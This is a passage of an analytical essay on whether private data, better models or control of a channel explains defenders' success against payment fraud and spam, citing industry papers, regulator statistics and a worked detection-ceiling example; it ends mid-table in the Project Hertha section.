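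This experiment changes the data and keeps the general model design, so it supports the private-data view at least as much as the better-models view. It is also a poor guide to how a good conventional model would do without histories. The version given only transaction fields caught 0.33% of fraud, less than the 0.5% that random selection would catch, while the boosted trees in the live test caught 7.39%. The two models were tested on different payments, but the gap suggests that the stripped-down network made poor use of transaction fields.

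### What the old model could see

Ant International owned the histories before it built the new model. It is much less clear whether the boosted trees could use them, because Han and colleagues do not list the trees' inputs. Both they and the *TRIDENT-Seq* paper describe the usual practice, in which engineers calculate statistics from past activity and feed them to the trees. The trees therefore probably had some summary of each customer's past. Han and colleagues do not establish that the trees also had summaries of the card's and the device's past, or any information about relations between users.

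How much of the gain came from the model depends on what data the trees had. If they had good summaries of everything, the model produced the gain by finding patterns that the summaries had lost. If they had only a few, part of the gain came from records that the old system could not read, and engineers might have captured some of it by writing more fields for the trees. In that case, the new system both raised the detection ceiling and got closer to it. The live test measured the two effects together.

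The earlier neural network more than doubled the trees' recall and uses a design meant for the same kind of table. This does not settle the matter, because the researchers again do not say that it had the same inputs as the trees.

The companion paper makes credit even harder to assign. *TRIDENT-Seq*, by Han and colleagues, reports the same two reductions, 37.7% in chargebacks and 37.9% in overall losses, for a model that it describes as using only histories. The two papers very likely describe the same deployed system. If so, it is unclear how much the transaction fields and user relations added to the live result.

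Experiments that vary data and models separately, such as the Bank for International Settlements' Project Hertha, are better suited to measuring how much each contributes. Ant International's test does show that a company can cut its losses by about a quarter without observing anything new about its customers, which is most of what proponents of better models claim about a single defender.

### Better models and fewer labels

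Labels are the scarcest part of a defender's data, so a better model that needed fewer of them would be very useful. In three businesses, Ant International compared its pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch.

On two groups of merchants, the pretrained network with 25% of the labels beat the version trained from scratch with all of them. Recall was 8.33% against 7.81% on an online marketplace, and 10.16% against 8.11% on a pool of other merchants. The marketplace result could be chance, since the scratch version's recall varied by nearly two percentage points between runs. The difference was much larger on the third business, the AlipayHK wallet, where the pretrained network reached 27.75% with 10% of the labels and the scratch version reached 10.41% with all of them. That 10% contained only 76 confirmed frauds.

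A better training method can therefore make up for a shortage of labels, as the better-models view predicts, but this one did so by using more of another kind of private data. The *TRIDENT-Seq* experiments began with 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, and a company without such histories could not copy the method. The histories could come from another business. With 10% of the labels, the model for the pool of merchants did better after pretraining on the marketplace's histories than on the pool's own, probably because the marketplace's were almost four times as long. With 25% of the labels, the pool's own histories worked better.

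### Revolut and Visa

The digital bank Revolut has published a model of the same general type. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, including payments, movements within the app and messages from the bank. Compared with Revolut's existing fraud model, recall was 33% higher for the version with 10 million parameters, 66% higher with 100 million and 65% higher with 1 billion.

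These are relative figures, because Revolut treats the absolute ones as commercially sensitive. If the old model caught 30 frauds in 100, a 66% improvement means the new one catches about 50, and if the old one caught 50, the new one catches 83. The researchers do not describe the old model or its inputs, and they tested on stored data.

They also did not hold the number of interventions fixed. Precision rose by only 12% for the middle-sized model. If recall and precision refer to the same threshold, the new model must have flagged about 48% more payments than the old one (1.66 divided by 1.12), so some of the extra recall came from stopping more customers. Ant International's fixed budget ruled that out.

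The comparison between sizes is more useful, because all three models were trained on the same records. Going from 10 million to 100 million parameters raised recall by about 25%. Going to 1 billion raised precision by about 4% but did not improve recall.

The researchers also added a modest set of profile fields to the smallest model's event data, such as the customer's plan, region and the dates of early account milestones. Fraud recall rose by 86%, more than three times the gain from a tenfold increase in model size.

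Ostroukhov and colleagues also report that the largest version of their model, PRAGMA, which has a billion parameters, scored 47% worse on money laundering than the bank's smaller, older system. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the researchers put only a simple classifier on top of PRAGMA and did not adapt the model itself to the task. But the bank's system also had better information, because it uses connections between customers, while PRAGMA uses only each customer's own history.

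Visa has published two such models. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22.5% improvement over Visa's production model on an undisclosed measure of how well each detects anomalous transactions. Visa does not disclose how often either model raises a false alarm, and it trained the two models on different datasets, so the comparison does not hold the data constant.

The paper's internal comparisons show how much performance depends on model design. The team gave its models about 400 fields that engineers had built for the task. A network that used only the current payment and its fields beat the production model by 7.7%. Networks that also used previous payments ranged from 12.9% worse to 22.5% better, depending on how they combined the fields with the payment history. When the team removed the engineered fields, performance fell to about 90% below the production model.

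At Visa, histories were nearly useless without hand-built fields, while at Ant International they were the most useful input. The most likely reason is that Visa's model read only eight transactions at a time, and the hand-built fields probably summarized a longer stretch of the card's past. Histories in Ant International's wallet business averaged 126 events.

Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, trained the second Visa model on a sample of about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. They report a 111% improvement over the deployed system in detecting abnormal behaviour. This was again an undisclosed measure on stored data, from 2020 to 2022, and Visa had not yet put the model into production. The two Visa models cannot be ranked by their improvements of 22% and 111%, because they were compared with different reference systems on measures that nobody outside the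 company can inspect.

### Stripe and card testing

Thieves with stolen card numbers often make tiny purchases to find out which cards still work, which is known as card testing. A few hundred of these purchases can go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of genuine orders on a large retailer's site. Sands said on the podcast that Stripe went from detecting 59% of card-testing attacks on large merchants to detecting 97% when it switched to its payments foundation model, so the share it missed fell from 41% to 3%. Stripe announced what appears to be the same change as a 64% increase, which is the relative rise from 59% to 97%.

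The model recognises the attack as a sequence. Sands gave the example of 200 nearly identical requests, sent about 40 seconds apart through a rotating set of internet addresses. She called recent history (what a card, device or group of cards has done in the last few minutes or transactions) "a huge unlock". This matches Ant International's experience, and in both cases it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a new kind of input.

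Stripe's figures cover only large merchants and omit the false alarms, the number of merchants and the period. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from Stripe's more detailed numbers that the new model did very well for big users but about the same as the earlier systems, or slightly worse, for others.

Calculating a detection rate also requires a list of the attacks that took place, and for card testing Stripe partly made that list itself. It had to develop new ways to label these transactions before it could train a model on them. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, the company combined machine estimates with manual reviews and information on new attack types. A 97% detection rate can only refer to the attacks that this process found.

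Sands added that before Stripe let the foundation model block anything, it used the model to find suspected card tests, had experts check them and trained the old model on the results. The old model "started doing way better". This makes data and models harder to separate, because the better model produced better data, which then improved the old model.

David Mattei, an analyst at Datos Insights, gave American Banker an explanation closer to the private-data view. He noted that the newer tools against card testing all come from companies that see traffic across many merchants and banks. A card tester who makes one small purchase in each of 200 shops is almost invisible to any single shop, whatever model the shop runs.

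### A component that Google gave away

In 2023 Google announced RETVec, a small network that turns text into numbers for a classifier. Spammers disguise words with lookalike letters, invisible characters and deliberate misspellings, and RETVec is trained to be less sensitive to these changes. When Google replaced the older component in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec, the spam detection rate rose by 38%, false positives fell by 19.4% and the model's computing load fell by 83%.

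The new component has only about 200,000 parameters and let Google shrink the classifier's main network. Google credits the gains to these model changes and mentions no new data. It did not give the starting rates, and the 38%, like the 20% it later reported for its language model, probably covers only part of Gmail's filtering. Even so, the improvement is real, because a stricter threshold could not have both caught more spam and raised fewer false alarms.

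Google published RETVec as open-source software, so a small mail provider, a researcher or a spammer can use it. None of them can reproduce the gain, because Google measured it in a classifier that works on Gmail's mail and benefits from Gmail's labels. The small provider would probably get some improvement, because RETVec itself resists disguised words. A spammer could use it to look for disguises that get past it, but would learn little about the rest of Gmail's filter.

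### Rivals with the same records

The obvious objection to this evidence is that every one of these models learned from private data or worked on it. Ant International, Revolut, Visa and Stripe each trained on their own customers' payments, and even the evidence for the component that Google gave away comes from its use in Gmail. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sands and was among those most impressed by the models, thought the most important lesson might be that AI strongly favours established platforms, because only they have the data to train such models.

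On this view, holding the data is not enough, because defenders with the same data get very different results from different models. The best support comes from experiments in which a company kept its records fixed and changed one modelling choice. For example, *InterFuse* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining the outputs of the same trained models, and TREASURE, from a team at Visa, compares several designs on one dataset.

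| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Type of network that reads the sequence of payments | 1.40, 1.44 or 2.12 times the deployed system's score |
| Yeh and colleagues | Weight of each training goal | 0.18, 1.88 or 2.12 times the deployed system's score |
| Han and colleagues | Pretraining method, with 10% of AlipayHK's labels | Recall of about 3% for three published methods, 27.75% for the company's own |
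| Jiang and colleagues | Method of combining the same models' outputs | Recall at a 1% budget 1.1 to 8.1 points above the best rival method |

The second row shows that a defender with excellent data can still do badly. With the same transactions and the same network, one plausible way of balancing the training goals produced a detector less than a fifth as good as the one Visa already had. The gap in the third row is unusually wide. The same comparison on Ant International's two merchant groups gave recall of 6.6% against 5.8% and 9.1% against 5.9%. In every row, the researchers who tuned the winning method also ran the losing ones, which tends to exaggerate differences.

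IBM's public set of 24 million simulated card transactions is closer to a case of rivals with equal data. Han and colleagues at Ant International ran their own model and five published designs on it, including Revolut's PRAGMA and Visa's TransactionGPT. At a 0.5% budget, recall ranged from 32% to 83%, with Ant International's model at the top. At a 0.1% budget, PRAGMA's design did slightly better than Ant International's, with recall of 37.7% against 36.4%. Simulated fraud may be easier to catch than real fraud. Revolut and Visa did not tune the versions of their designs that Ant International tested, but the range is too wide for tuning alone to explain.

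Hearn's account of Gmail cannot show whether a defender with the same records and worse engineers would also have won. The payment experiments suggest that such a defender would have caught much less spam, perhaps half as much or less, but they don't show whether it would still have beaten the spammers.

A better model can add only so much while the data stays fixed. Yeh and colleagues found that gains from making their model larger tailed off, while gains from adding more cardholders' transactions continued as far as they tested. Revolut similarly found that its model's recall stopped rising at 100 million parameters.

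A lead in modelling is also easier to lose than a lead in data. Ant International withheld the full design of its system, but its companion papers give the equations for pretraining and for combining the models. Another bank with long payment histories could try both methods. A fraudster can read the same papers and may have the computers to train such a model, but has no comparable set of other people's payment histories.

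## The view that control of the channel decides it

People who credit data or models think of defence mainly as telling attacks apart from ordinary activity. A company that runs a channel can also make it more expensive to abuse, even for attackers whom no detector has noticed. On the control view, this power explains most of the defenders' success. Google's handling of new Gmail accounts is one of the clearest examples, because the accounts were sold on a black market and the effect could be seen in their price.

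### The price of a Gmail account

Spammers wanted Gmail accounts in bulk, but Google could not simply charge for accounts because its reputation system needed huge numbers of honest users. Hearn says Google had to create "accounts that are free yet also cost money", meaning that one account would be free but thousands would be expensive.

Between 2006, when Google opened sign-ups to everyone, and 2010, Hearn's team worked on what amounted to a spam filter for sign-ups. One part generated a different encrypted program each time to check whether a script was filling in the form. Hearn says this "entirely wiped them out". Anyone who tripped the filter had to enter a code that Google sent to their phone. An honest user could do this in a minute, but a spammer needed a constant supply of phone numbers. Hearn credits this work with the fourfold rise in the price of Gmail accounts, from about $25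 to roughly $100 a thousand.

Ten cents an account is still cheap, and its effect depends on how many messages each account sends before Google closes it. If an account sends 100, then 1,000 messages cost the spammer $1 in accounts, compared with 25 cents at the old price. If it sends only ten, the same 1,000 messages cost $10. Faster detection and sign-up checks therefore make each other more valuable.

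The price of verified accounts could also fall. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 verified Google accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers were passing the phone check with free internet phone numbers, and with short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia that probably belonged to people paid to enter the codes. As these methods spread, the market price dropped by 30% to 40%.

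Google then penalised the phone carriers that sellers abused most, and the price recovered. According to Thomas's slides for the same study, Bandwidth.com, an internet phone carrier, accounted for 12% of a new batch of accounts, down from 80%. Some sellers had already moved to services the researchers had not seen. Thomas concluded that phone verification "requires reputation support", because Google had to know which carriers to distrust.

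More recently, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* described a Chinese-language shop that sold Gmail accounts from about $1.37 each. That is almost 14 times the price Hearn gave, but this is one shop's retail price, while Hearn quoted bulk prices.

### Chip cards, second factors and signed mail

The price of an account is a weak indicator of how much money people lose. Cases in which a channel's rules changed on a known date provide better evidence.

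The magnetic stripe on an old payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code for each payment, which makes copied data useless in a chip reader even if the shop gets no better at spotting thieves. American card networks encouraged shops to install these readers by changing who paid for counterfeit fraud. From 1 October 2015, the deadline for most merchants according to EcommerceBytes, the loss fell on the shop if it could not read the chip on a customer's card.

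European cards already had chips, but counterfeit copies still worked wherever terminals read the magnetic stripe. As other countries installed chip readers, thieves had fewer places to use the copies. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that counterfeit fraud in shops and at cash machines fell by 37% in 2020. The pandemic probably caused part of that fall by keeping people at home.

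Europe then applied a similar idea to online payments. Strong customer authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. For online payments, the code is valid only for one amount and one recipient, so a thief who steals it cannot redirect the money. According to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023), fraud on payments made without the physical card fell 12% in 2021, after the rule came in. Total card fraud fell to 0.028% of spending, the lowest share since the series began in 2008. This is only one year's change, and companies were improving their detectors at the same time.

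The latest figures are in the European Banking Authority and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). They cover 2022 to 2024, so they compare payments with and without the check instead of the years before and after it. Within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the recipient's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the fraud rate was 17 times that of domestic payments.

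The 17-fold gap greatly overstates the check's effect, because card payments to recipients outside the EEA were much riskier even with the check. The comparison is skewed the other way for bank transfers. Those with the check had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks skip it for safer transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The twofold gap within the EEA is a fairer guide, but it also depends on which payments banks choose to check.

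Email changed in a similar way in February 2024, when Gmail and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Gmail's rules apply to anyone who sends its users about 5,000 messages a day. In the mid-2000s Gmail could not tie about a quarter of legitimate mail to any domain, so refusing all unauthenticated mail would have blocked messages that people wanted. Once nearly all honest bulk senders sign their mail, a provider can treat a missing signature as a reason to refuse a message.

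A spammer can still buy a domain and sign mail from it correctly. But the rule gives the spammer an identity that can acquire a bad reputation, so in this case control of the channel produces better data. Few providers could have imposed the rule, because bulk senders can ignore a small mail company but need to reach Gmail users.

### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and followed them to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then made more than 100 purchases and could identify the bank that received the money for 76 of them. Those 76 payments went to only 13 banks.

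| What the shop needs | Largest suppliers in the study | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month, or less on hijacked computers |
| A domain name | One registrar supplied almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1 in bulk |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Setup fees and a wait of several days or weeks |

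Closing a shop's website costs the seller very little, but closing its bank account can stop sales for days. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain online payments to banks on a "financial blacklist". Investigators could update the list with a few undercover purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account.

The researchers kept buying for four months after the main study. Many sellers still used the same banks, and those that had moved mostly chose others the study had already found. Only one new bank appeared. This supports the claim that willing banks were scarce. But nobody had yet imposed the blacklist, so sellers had little reason to search hard for alternatives.

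Sellers also had limited room to absorb higher costs. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reported that direct costs took 70.8% of a spam programme's revenue, indirect costs took 12.8%, and 16.3% was profit. On those figures, a 23% rise in direct costs would wipe out the profit. In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, he said technical measures had "played minor roles, at best" in restraining this kind of crime. Hearn thought Gmail's filters had won, but he was judging by what reached Gmail users, while Savage was looking at whether the whole business still made money.

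Investigators later used the method against counterfeit sellers. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how they place a test order, trace the merchant account that takes the payment and complain to Visa or Mastercard. Payment processors that serve these sellers responded by building filters to reject test orders while letting real customers through. Some combined ordinary anti-fraud software with blacklists of suspected investigators.

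### Seeing an attack and being able to stop it

Control differs from data access because a company can have either one without the other. Visa, for example, scores payments but leaves the decision to the cardholder's bank. An operator of a bank transfer system may see money moving towards a suspicious account but have no legal right to hold it. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) describes a related complaint from banks, that people often expect them to compensate victims even when the fraud began somewhere the bank doesn't control.

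The reverse case is a check that stops attackers whom nobody has identified. If every sign-in requires a code from the owner's phone, a thief who has only the password fails, whether or not the sign-in looks unusual. Bisson (2019) explains in *Adding a Recovery Phone Number Blocks 100% of Automated Bot Attacks* that Google was more selective, asking for more proof when a sign-in looked suspicious, such as one from a new device. In a year-long study with two universities, Google found that having a recovery phone number on the account blocked every automated attack. That result does not cover a criminal who works on one victim by hand and persuades them to read out the code.

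Hearn makes the same distinction when he compares email with WhatsApp. A company that runs a closed messaging service can change the software or close an account at any time, which Hearn says makes everything "a million times easier". An email provider has that power only over its own users and can only filter mail from everyone else. Google used its power over its own users by connecting its spam filter to its web hosting, so that a page automatically lost its hosting when its link's reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, and Hearn built one that worked in real time.

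### How delay buys labels

A defender that can slow an attack gains time to find out what it is. Microsoft did this when it locked the Bad Rabbit file. Hearn suggested slowing email from unknown senders until a few volunteers had looked at it.

The benefit is easy to estimate with invented numbers. Suppose that a provider has to deliver 5,500 messages to collect enough spam reports, and that readers take 30 minutes to report what they receive. The number that get through is then

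messages delivered = 5,500 + sending rate × 30 minutes

A spammer who sends 1,000 messages a minute gets 35,500 through. If the provider limits unknown senders to 50 a minute, 7,000 get through. A stricter limit can't bring the total below 5,500, because the provider's model still needs reports from readers. Going lower would take readers who report more often or a model that needs fewer reports.

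Payments need much longer delays. Nguyen and colleagues measured how long banks took to block defrauded cards. If banks discovered fraudulent transfers equally slowly, holding transfers for an hour would catch about 1% of the fraud, and holding them for a day would catch about 30%.

The EU, by contrast, has required banks in the euro area to complete instant transfers within ten seconds since October 2025, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Over the three years before that, according to EBA and ECB figures, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so fraud per transfer rose by about 39%. But the value of fraud per euro transferred fell by about 9%. The new law also requires banks to check the recipient's name against the account before the customer pays, which partly replaces the lost delay.

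### Whether the fraud just moves

The strongest evidence against the control view is that criminals go around the checks. A chip protects a payment in a shop, but a thief with stolen card details can type them into a website. In 2024, online and other remote payments made up about 28% of European card spending and 83% of card fraud. Online shopping would have attracted fraud anyway, so these figures don't prove that chips drove thieves online, but they do show where thieves still have opportunities.

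The move from cards to bank transfers is better documented. The ECB warned that its success against card fraud might lead criminals to target cardholders directly, according to Vixio's *SCA Success As ECB Reports Lowest Card Fraud Since Records Began*, and French regulators had already seen a shift towards scams in which the victim makes the payment. From 2023 to 2024, card fraud in the EEA rose by 4%, while fraud on bank transfers rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion. The share of transfer fraud that involved tricking the payer rose from 65% to 74%.

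These figures imply that fraud by tricking the payer grew by roughly €0.5 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. Total payment fraud grew by €0.6 billion, so most of the increase came from the kind of fraud that authentication does least to stop. The EBA (2025) says that strong authentication remains effective against "the fraud types it was designed to mitigate". Processors in the United States and elsewhere describe a similar shift. Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that payment crime fell overall at the Dutch processor Adyen but moved to forms that are harder to spot, including abuse by customers.

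Supporters of the control view can reply that moving to another channel is hard for thieves. A thief can test thousands of stolen card numbers automatically, but usually has to work on each transfer victim individually. In 2024 there were about 17 million fraudulent card payments in the EEA, averaging €76, and about 1.2 million fraudulent transfers, averaging €2,155. The authorities describe total fraud as stable at around 0.002% of the value of payments. That is weak reassurance, because the amount stolen rose by 17% in a year and rounding the rate to one digit can hide a large change.

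The evidence therefore supports the control view for particular channels. The view explains total losses much less convincingly, because a rule can work as intended on cards while fraud grows on transfers.

### What honest users pay

Controls also make things harder for honest users. If a phone number has been used for too many verifications, Google's *Verify your account* tells users to borrow one from a friend or family member. A spammer who buys SIM cards in bulk may find this easier than someone who shares a phone with a large family. Phone checks can also reduce privacy. Hearn points out that many countries do not allow anonymous SIM cards, so a phone check can let a government link an account to a person.

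Cutting off payments can do more serious harm, because it works whether or not the target deserves it. Banks and payment companies have closed the accounts of people who sell legal sexual content, often without warning or a way to appeal. A blacklist of banks would also block any honest merchants who used those banks.

European regulators accepted more fraud in exchange for convenience. They allowed exemptions for contactless payments, regular bills and small amounts, and in 2024 strong authentication covered only 40% of card payments by number. Customers may now be willing to accept more checks. *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Europeans increasingly accept them when a bank clearly links them to fraud prevention. But shops care whether customers complete a purchase after a check, and accepting checks in principle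 doesn't guarantee that.

### Knowing where to apply control

A universal check needs no private data, but it annoys customers the most. To apply checks selectively, a defender has to know where the risk is, which brings back the disputes about data and models. Under European law, a bank with a low fraud rate may skip strong authentication on a remote payment of up to €500 if it assesses the payment as low-risk, so better detection lets the bank bother its customers less.

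Replacing the check with a model has had discouraging results. In 2024, remote card payments made under this exemption had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments, even though a detector had judged them safer than usual. The EBA and ECB suspect that criminals target payments likely to qualify for exemptions, so part of the problem may be that criminals can learn from the detector's decisions where the check is missing.

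Finding a chokepoint also takes information. Levchenko and colleagues needed spam feeds from several companies and a cooperative card issuer to identify the banks. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* argues that banks still need intelligence on merchant accounts to stop fake shops before they defraud anyone. Recorded Future sells such intelligence, but the account filtering McCoy described makes the claim plausible.

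Even so, finding a chokepoint probably takes less data than training a good detector. University researchers mapped the banks behind most of the spam trade using three months of spam feeds, one of them labelled by people, and just over 100 purchases. Once investigators identify a bank, blocking it works against every seller who uses it, including those who have never sent a message that could be used to train a filter.

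### The argument for defending downstream of AI models

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that defences against AI misuse should mostly sit outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

The main reason given for this view is that a model asked to write an email lacks the context to tell whether it is for phishing. A phishing email may ask someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The attachment or the linked page makes it malicious, and the attacker never has to show those to the model. A developer could only prevent the model from writing phishing emails by making it refuse to write emails at all. Better training would not supply the missing information, but the mail provider that receives the message can inspect the link.

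They allow exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. A company that runs a closed model can also review an account's requests together and detect misuse that no single request reveals. They accept that downstream defences burden the rest of society, which has to adapt to tools that others profit from. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), agrees with much of this but objects to any blanket rule about where defences belong, since some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

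The essay's remedy for phishing is better "email scanners and URL blacklists", so it supports the control view less than it may seem to. Both are detectors that work because the mail provider has information that the model lacks. The argument shows why a defender should act where it can see the attack's context, but not whether the provider should spend its next dollar on a better scanner or on a rule, such as a second factor at login, that makes a stolen password useless even when the scanner misses the email.

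## What happens when data and models are varied separately

The payment companies usually changed their data and models together, as Ant International probably did in its live test, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their results. A cleaner comparison changes one and holds the other fixed. Statistical theory predicts the result of such a comparison, and researchers have run versions of it on a simulated banking system and on general language models.

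### The detection ceiling

A detector knows a case only by the values of its fields. Let F(x) be the share of fraudulent cases that have a particular combination of values x, and let L(x) be the share of legitimate cases that have it. The total variation distance between the two groups is half the sum of the differences over every possible combination:

TV = ½ × Σ |F(x) − L(x)|

It is 0 if fraud and legitimate activity look identical, and 1 if they never share a combination. It is also the widest gap that any test on those fields can open between the two groups. A detector is such a test, so

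recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Flagging a combination x adds F(x) to the detector's recall and L(x) to its false-positive rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore largest when the detector flags every combination for which F(x) is greater than L(x) and no others, and it then equals TV. No architecture, training method or amount of computing power can produce a larger gap from the same fields.

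Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to whether anyone can tell machine-written text from human writing. The paper also shows that a detector that knows F and L exactly can reach the limit by checking which of the two makes the case more likely.

A new field can raise this ceiling, but a better model can only move a detector towards it. Labels also help a detector get close to the ceiling, because it has to estimate F and L from confirmed cases. Twenty yes-or-no fields have more than a million possible combinations, and a bank with 2,000 confirmed frauds has seen fraud in at most 2,000 of them, so the model has to estimate the rest from similar cases. More labels give it more cases to work from and a better design improves its estimates, so each can partly make up for a lack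 of the other.

A number calculated from existing fields, such as a customer's purchases in the past week, does not raise the best accuracy any model could reach if the detector already receives the underlying records. It can still help a great deal, because a simple model may be unable to calculate it.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank receives messages asking it to change customers' contact details, and the only signal it has is whether the wording is odd. Odd wording appears in 60% of the fraudulent messages and 10% of the legitimate ones. The largest gap any model can achieve between recall and false-positive rate is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.1| + |0.4 − 0.9|) = 0.5. Flagging every message with odd wording already achieves this, with 60% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, so a more sophisticated model cannot do better.

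The fraudsters then start using a strong writing model, and odd wording appears in only 10% of their messages. The ceiling falls to 0 because any rule the bank applies to the wording will now flag fraudulent and legitimate messages at the same rate. Neither a more capable model nor a million more labels would help.

The bank also records whether each message came from a device the customer had used before. An unfamiliar device appears in 95% of fraudulent cases and 5% of legitimate ones, so the ceiling is 0.9 however the message is worded.

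| What the detector observes | Ceiling before the writing model | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.5 | 0 |
| Device | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wording and device | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row assumes that wording and device are unrelated within each group. Wording alone is worth 0.5 but adds nothing to the ceiling once the bank knows the device, because an unfamiliar device points to fraud however the message is worded. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) explains that nobody can judge a field's contribution in isolation, even in simple cases like this one. It also proves that an extra field never makes an ideal detector worse. A real detector can get worse, because it has to learn about more fields from the same labels.

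*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* argues that each useful field leaves less room for the next one to improve the result. In the example, a third field could raise the ceiling by at most 0.1.

The ceiling can mislead a bank with a small intervention budget, however. Suppose that 1,000 messages in a million are fraudulent and the bank can check 5,000. Unfamiliar devices account for 950 of the frauds and 49,950 legitimate messages, so checking 5,000 of these at random would catch about 93 frauds. Only 570 frauds and 4,995 legitimate messages combine an unfamiliar device with odd wording, so checking 5,000 of those would catch about 512. Once the fraudsters use the writing model to fix their wording, the bank is back to catching about 93, a drop of more than four-fifths, even though the ceiling is still 0.9.

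Repeated observations of the same field can raise the ceiling. If the bank sees five independent messages from each sender and flags anyone who sends two or more with odd wording, it catches 91% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 8% of honest customers. The ceiling rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if two sources differ at all, the distance between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

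Detecting a small difference takes many samples, though. If fraudsters cut their odd wording to 12% of messages, against 10% for honest customers, the bank would need roughly 450 messages per sender to get back to a ceiling of 0.5. If they cut it to 10%, no number would be enough. This is one reason a central place in the network is valuable and attackers change identity so often.

### Fields that attackers can change

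Fraudsters can also change the device field, at a price. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) describes login systems, such as Google's, that ask for another code when the device and browser differ too much from the customer's usual profile.

Criminals now sell what a thief needs to pass this check. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) examines a market for profiles stolen by malware. Each profile contains a victim's passwords, cookies and the details that make the buyer's browser look like the victim's. If half the fraudsters in the example bought convincing profiles, about 48% of fraudulent cases would involve an unfamiliar device, instead of 95%, and the ceiling would drop from 0.9 to about 0.43.

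How long a field stays useful therefore depends on how hard it is to change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, using 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. They described each site by 30 fields and trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to boosted trees. The classifiers labelled between 93% and 97% of unaltered sites correctly.

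The researchers then searched for the set of changes that would make each detected phishing site pass as legitimate with the least effort. They assigned one or two units of effort to changes that an operator can make within a day or so, such as tidying up links or installing a free security certificate, and four or eight to changes that take weeks, such as building up visitor numbers. The median effort needed to evade detection was two units for each of the four classifiers. More than 80% of the changes involved three low-effort fields.

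Removing most of the fields that are cheap for attackers to change improved resistance to attack more than changing the classifier did. When the researchers kept mainly the slow-changing fields and assumed attackers could not fully clean those up, the tree-based classifiers resisted every affordable attack on 17% to 19% of the sites. The median cost of attacking the other sites stayed the same because one cheap field remained.

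These attacks are simulated, and the researchers chose the prices. Their attacker always finds the cheapest route, which a real one might not. They conclude that no classifier can avoid the limit without different fields or different costs, but their proof assumes that cheap changes already work against the classifier. A classifier that ignored the cheap fields would avoid the limit, although it would lose whatever those fields contributed. As a compromise, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) proposes training the classifier with an estimate of what each field costs an attacker to change. Model design therefore still matters against an attacker who adapts, because it determines how heavily the detector relies on fields that are easy to fake.

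### Project Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, ran an experiment with the Bank of England that varied both data and models. *Project Hertha* (BIS Innovation Hub, 2025) tested whether analysis of payment-system data could help banks find criminal networks while using as few data points as possible. A criminal network can spread its accounts over several banks, so no single bank can follow the money all the way through.

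The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* uses synthetic data because the team could not find real data of this kind with the criminal accounts labelled. The data covers 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records generated the ordinary activity, which the team adjusted to match British payment statistics. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, including ones where many accounts pay into one, where money splits up and comes back together, and where it moves in a circle. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal.

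Each bank had full data on its own customers, across all their payment methods. The payment system had data for every bank, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. In a third arrangement, which the BIS calls active collaboration, each bank added the payment system's risk score to its own model as an extra field.

The team compared boosted trees with UniTTab, a deep-learning model designed for data in tables. It trained both on labelled examples of seven types of scheme from the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. It withheld the labels of the other three types from training to imitate criminals who invent new schemes. The table gives average precision.

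| Data | Model | Known schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Boosted trees | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.44 (0.48 in a chart) |
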